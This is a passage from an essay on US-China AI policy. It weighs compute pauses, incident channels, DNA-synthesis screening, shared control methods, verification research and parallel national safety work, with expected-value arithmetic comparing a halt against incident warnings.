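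Gan chose the payoffs and growth rates, so the exact months mean little. But his result points to a conflict, because freezing compute during the pause would give the two countries more time while also preserving the American advantage in chips, which China would have strong reason to resist.

### Are neutral measures too weak to matter?

The measures that would shift the balance least also seem to reduce the danger least. Abiri notes that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would be much closer to a limit. More capable AI brings both power and much of the danger, so a rule strict enough to prevent a loss of control will usually weaken at least one side.

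This is the best objection to relying on neutral measures, and it is mostly right, but power and safety are less closely linked than it implies. The common cap at 100 changes the balance completely but may not make the world any safer, while some neutral measures could reduce the danger a lot.

Some protection against AI-designed pathogens can come from outside the AI industry. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. If every such company in the United States and China did this, terrorists would find it harder to turn an AI's instructions into a weapon, and neither country would have to slow its AI development. Determined groups might still make their own DNA, so this wouldn't remove the danger.

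A reliable method for controlling advanced AI could do even more, if anyone found one. Each country would want its rival to use it, as with the early locks on nuclear weapons. But as with reliable weapons, a method that made Chinese systems trustworthy might lead China's armed forces to use many more of them. The United States might still want to share it, because an uncontrolled Chinese superintelligence would be worse for Americans than a somewhat better Chinese army.

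Stricter AI agreements depend on verification research, although it doesn't make any AI system safer by itself. The research takes years, so governments that wait until they want a treaty may be unable to check compliance with it. Barnett argues that they could keep the option of a treaty open today at relatively small cost. He warns that once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, a treaty would have to cover the few chips needed to run it as well as the thousands needed to train it, and nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

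Safety work inside each country may also help. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital. Each government can make its own laboratories more careful without trusting the other. In Gan's model, a pause lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9 when both countries do verified safety research, because the research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

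A weak measure can also be worth more than a strong one if governments are much more likely to adopt it. Suppose a halt would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent but has only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Negotiating for it reduces the danger by 0.4 percentage points on average. If incident warnings would cut the chance of an accidental war from 1 to 0.5 per cent and are 90 per cent likely to work, they reduce the danger by 0.45 points. But someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, and that a halt would cut it to 10, should expect negotiating to reduce the danger by 2 points, more than four times as much as the warnings.
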